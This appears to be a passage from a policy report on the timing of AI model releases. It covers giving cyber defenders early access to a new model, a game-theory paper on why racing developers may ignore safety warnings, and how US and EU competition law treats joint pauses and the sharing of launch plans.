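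The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. With a single fault, the typical best window is 12 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random to reflect disagreement among the simulated experts, giving defenders early access was best in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for three earlier upgrades. But they had no public data on the losses caused by delay, and they assumed that the developer counts the defender's losses as its own. A developer that cares less about the defender's losses would choose a shorter window.

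Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 faults in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This shows that early access can help a well-staffed defender, though it doesn't show how many attacks the fixes prevented.

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers for future work, where a release forecast would matter most. Suppose a developer plans a 24-week window, but a rival will release an equally capable model to the public in week 10. Attackers will catch up in week 10 whatever the first developer does, so the last 14 weeks of its window cost 0.7 and protect nobody. An accurate forecast would let it end the window sooner and tell defenders to fix the worst faults first. But if it ends the window in week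 10 and the rival doesn't launch until week 30, it will have given attackers the model 14 weeks too early.

Defenders without early access can use a public forecast to schedule staff and prepare users for urgent updates. They need a lot of notice, because a patch in this model protects only 22% of users two weeks after it ships and takes about nine weeks to reach everyone. They also need to know what the new AI model can do, because with a single fault, early access reduced attacks by 23% for Mythos Preview but by only 14% for the earlier step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Attackers can read the forecast too, and may hurry to use their saved faults before defenders get a better AI model.

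### Why developers may ignore warnings

A developer that discovers a danger in its own model could warn its rivals as well as defenders. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines whether rivals would heed such a warning. In the paper's model, two developers each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

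The paper finds that developers can wait for too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear losing their position in the race. Suppose a safety project costs 5 and prevents a disaster that would cost 50. A developer without rivals should start the project once the risk exceeds 10%. If it would also lose a lead worth 15 by doing the project, it should wait until the risk exceeds 40%. Two such developers that both estimate the risk at 30% would do nothing, although both would gain if they carried out the project together and kept their relative positions.

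A forecast that a rival is about to launch can make this worse. If the forecast leads the developer to believe that the project would now make it lose 25 in position, the threshold rises to 60%. The developer then needs much stronger evidence before it will act, even though the danger hasn't changed.

Warnings can also look like attempts to slow a rival down. The paper finds that a developer can undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing only the parts that make the danger look severe. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a test detects it 80% of the time but gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If developer A runs the test once and reports an alarm, developer B should put the chance of danger at 67%. If B knows that A ran the test five times independently and would report any alarm but hide the other results, B should put the chance at only 38%, even though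 the reported alarm is just as genuine.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. A plausible reason is that A gains little by exaggerating if B will soon run the same test. In the example, an alarm in B's own independent test would raise B's estimate from 38% to 83%. Developers that want to be believed should therefore share the test and all its results, unless doing so would reveal how to cause the harm.

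Tan is more pessimistic about a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everyone can see. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, even a warning that developers believe changes little unless it leads to new penalties or a different division of the gains. The warning can speed up the race if developers think their own AI is safer than their rival's, because each then has more reason to try to win. Verification solves the problem of distrust without removing the reward for winning.

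### Competition law

Developers could avoid many forecasting errors by telling each other their real plans, but this could be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output, regardless of the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as such an agreement, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

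A developer that pauses on its own raises little concern because there is no agreement. In one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails.

Felstead considers separate contracts with the auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

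Safety may not be a sufficient defence. Felstead cites a case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risk from advanced AI could be far greater, but few companies would want to spend years in litigation to find out. A law that required developers to pause at a certain level of danger would largely remove the problem, because they would be complying with the law rather than agreeing with each other to pause.

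Exchanging plans is also risky under competition law, even if nobody promises anything. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break that law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies distinguished such information from prices, output and strategic plans. Developers can therefore share details of a fault or an attack more safely than the date of their next launch.

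The US currently has no government guidance on wider cooperation. At the end of its term, the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors, saying they were no longer reliable, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidelines. The uncertainty affects even narrow cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models.

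European law can reach further. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official said the Commission could pursue collusion through pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement, because an exchange of information can be enough. The remark was about prices, but launch dates can be commercially sensitive too. The Commission has also punished companies for limiting quality. It fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

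An outsider who forecasts launches from public information is in a different position, because the forecaster has no agreement with the developers and they haven't exchanged secrets. A developer can read the forecast and choose its own date. This would change if several developers gave a platform their confidential dates and it gave them all a combined forecast. Mayer Brown notes that two US appeals court rulings on pricing algorithms depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A court could ask the same question about a forecasting service, or about an evaluator that works inside several companies and passes their plans between them.

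Developers' public statements are harder to classify. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a conditional forecast of Anthropic's behaviour, but a rival could also read it as an offer. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that, after Amodei's September essay and other executives' replies, a lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs claim could harm paying subscribers. It is for the court to decide whether public endorsements amount to an agreement.

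*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on their pace. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded to such ideas by saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use them to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming, suggesting that existing law left room for cooperation on safety and saying that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

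Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. Mondaq cautions that the department's answer would not bind private plaintiffs, though a court might find it persuasive. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing US protections for joint research would only partly cover pacing agreements. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. For now, a developer that wants to plan around a rival's launch takes less legal risk by using an outsider's forecast than by calling the rival.
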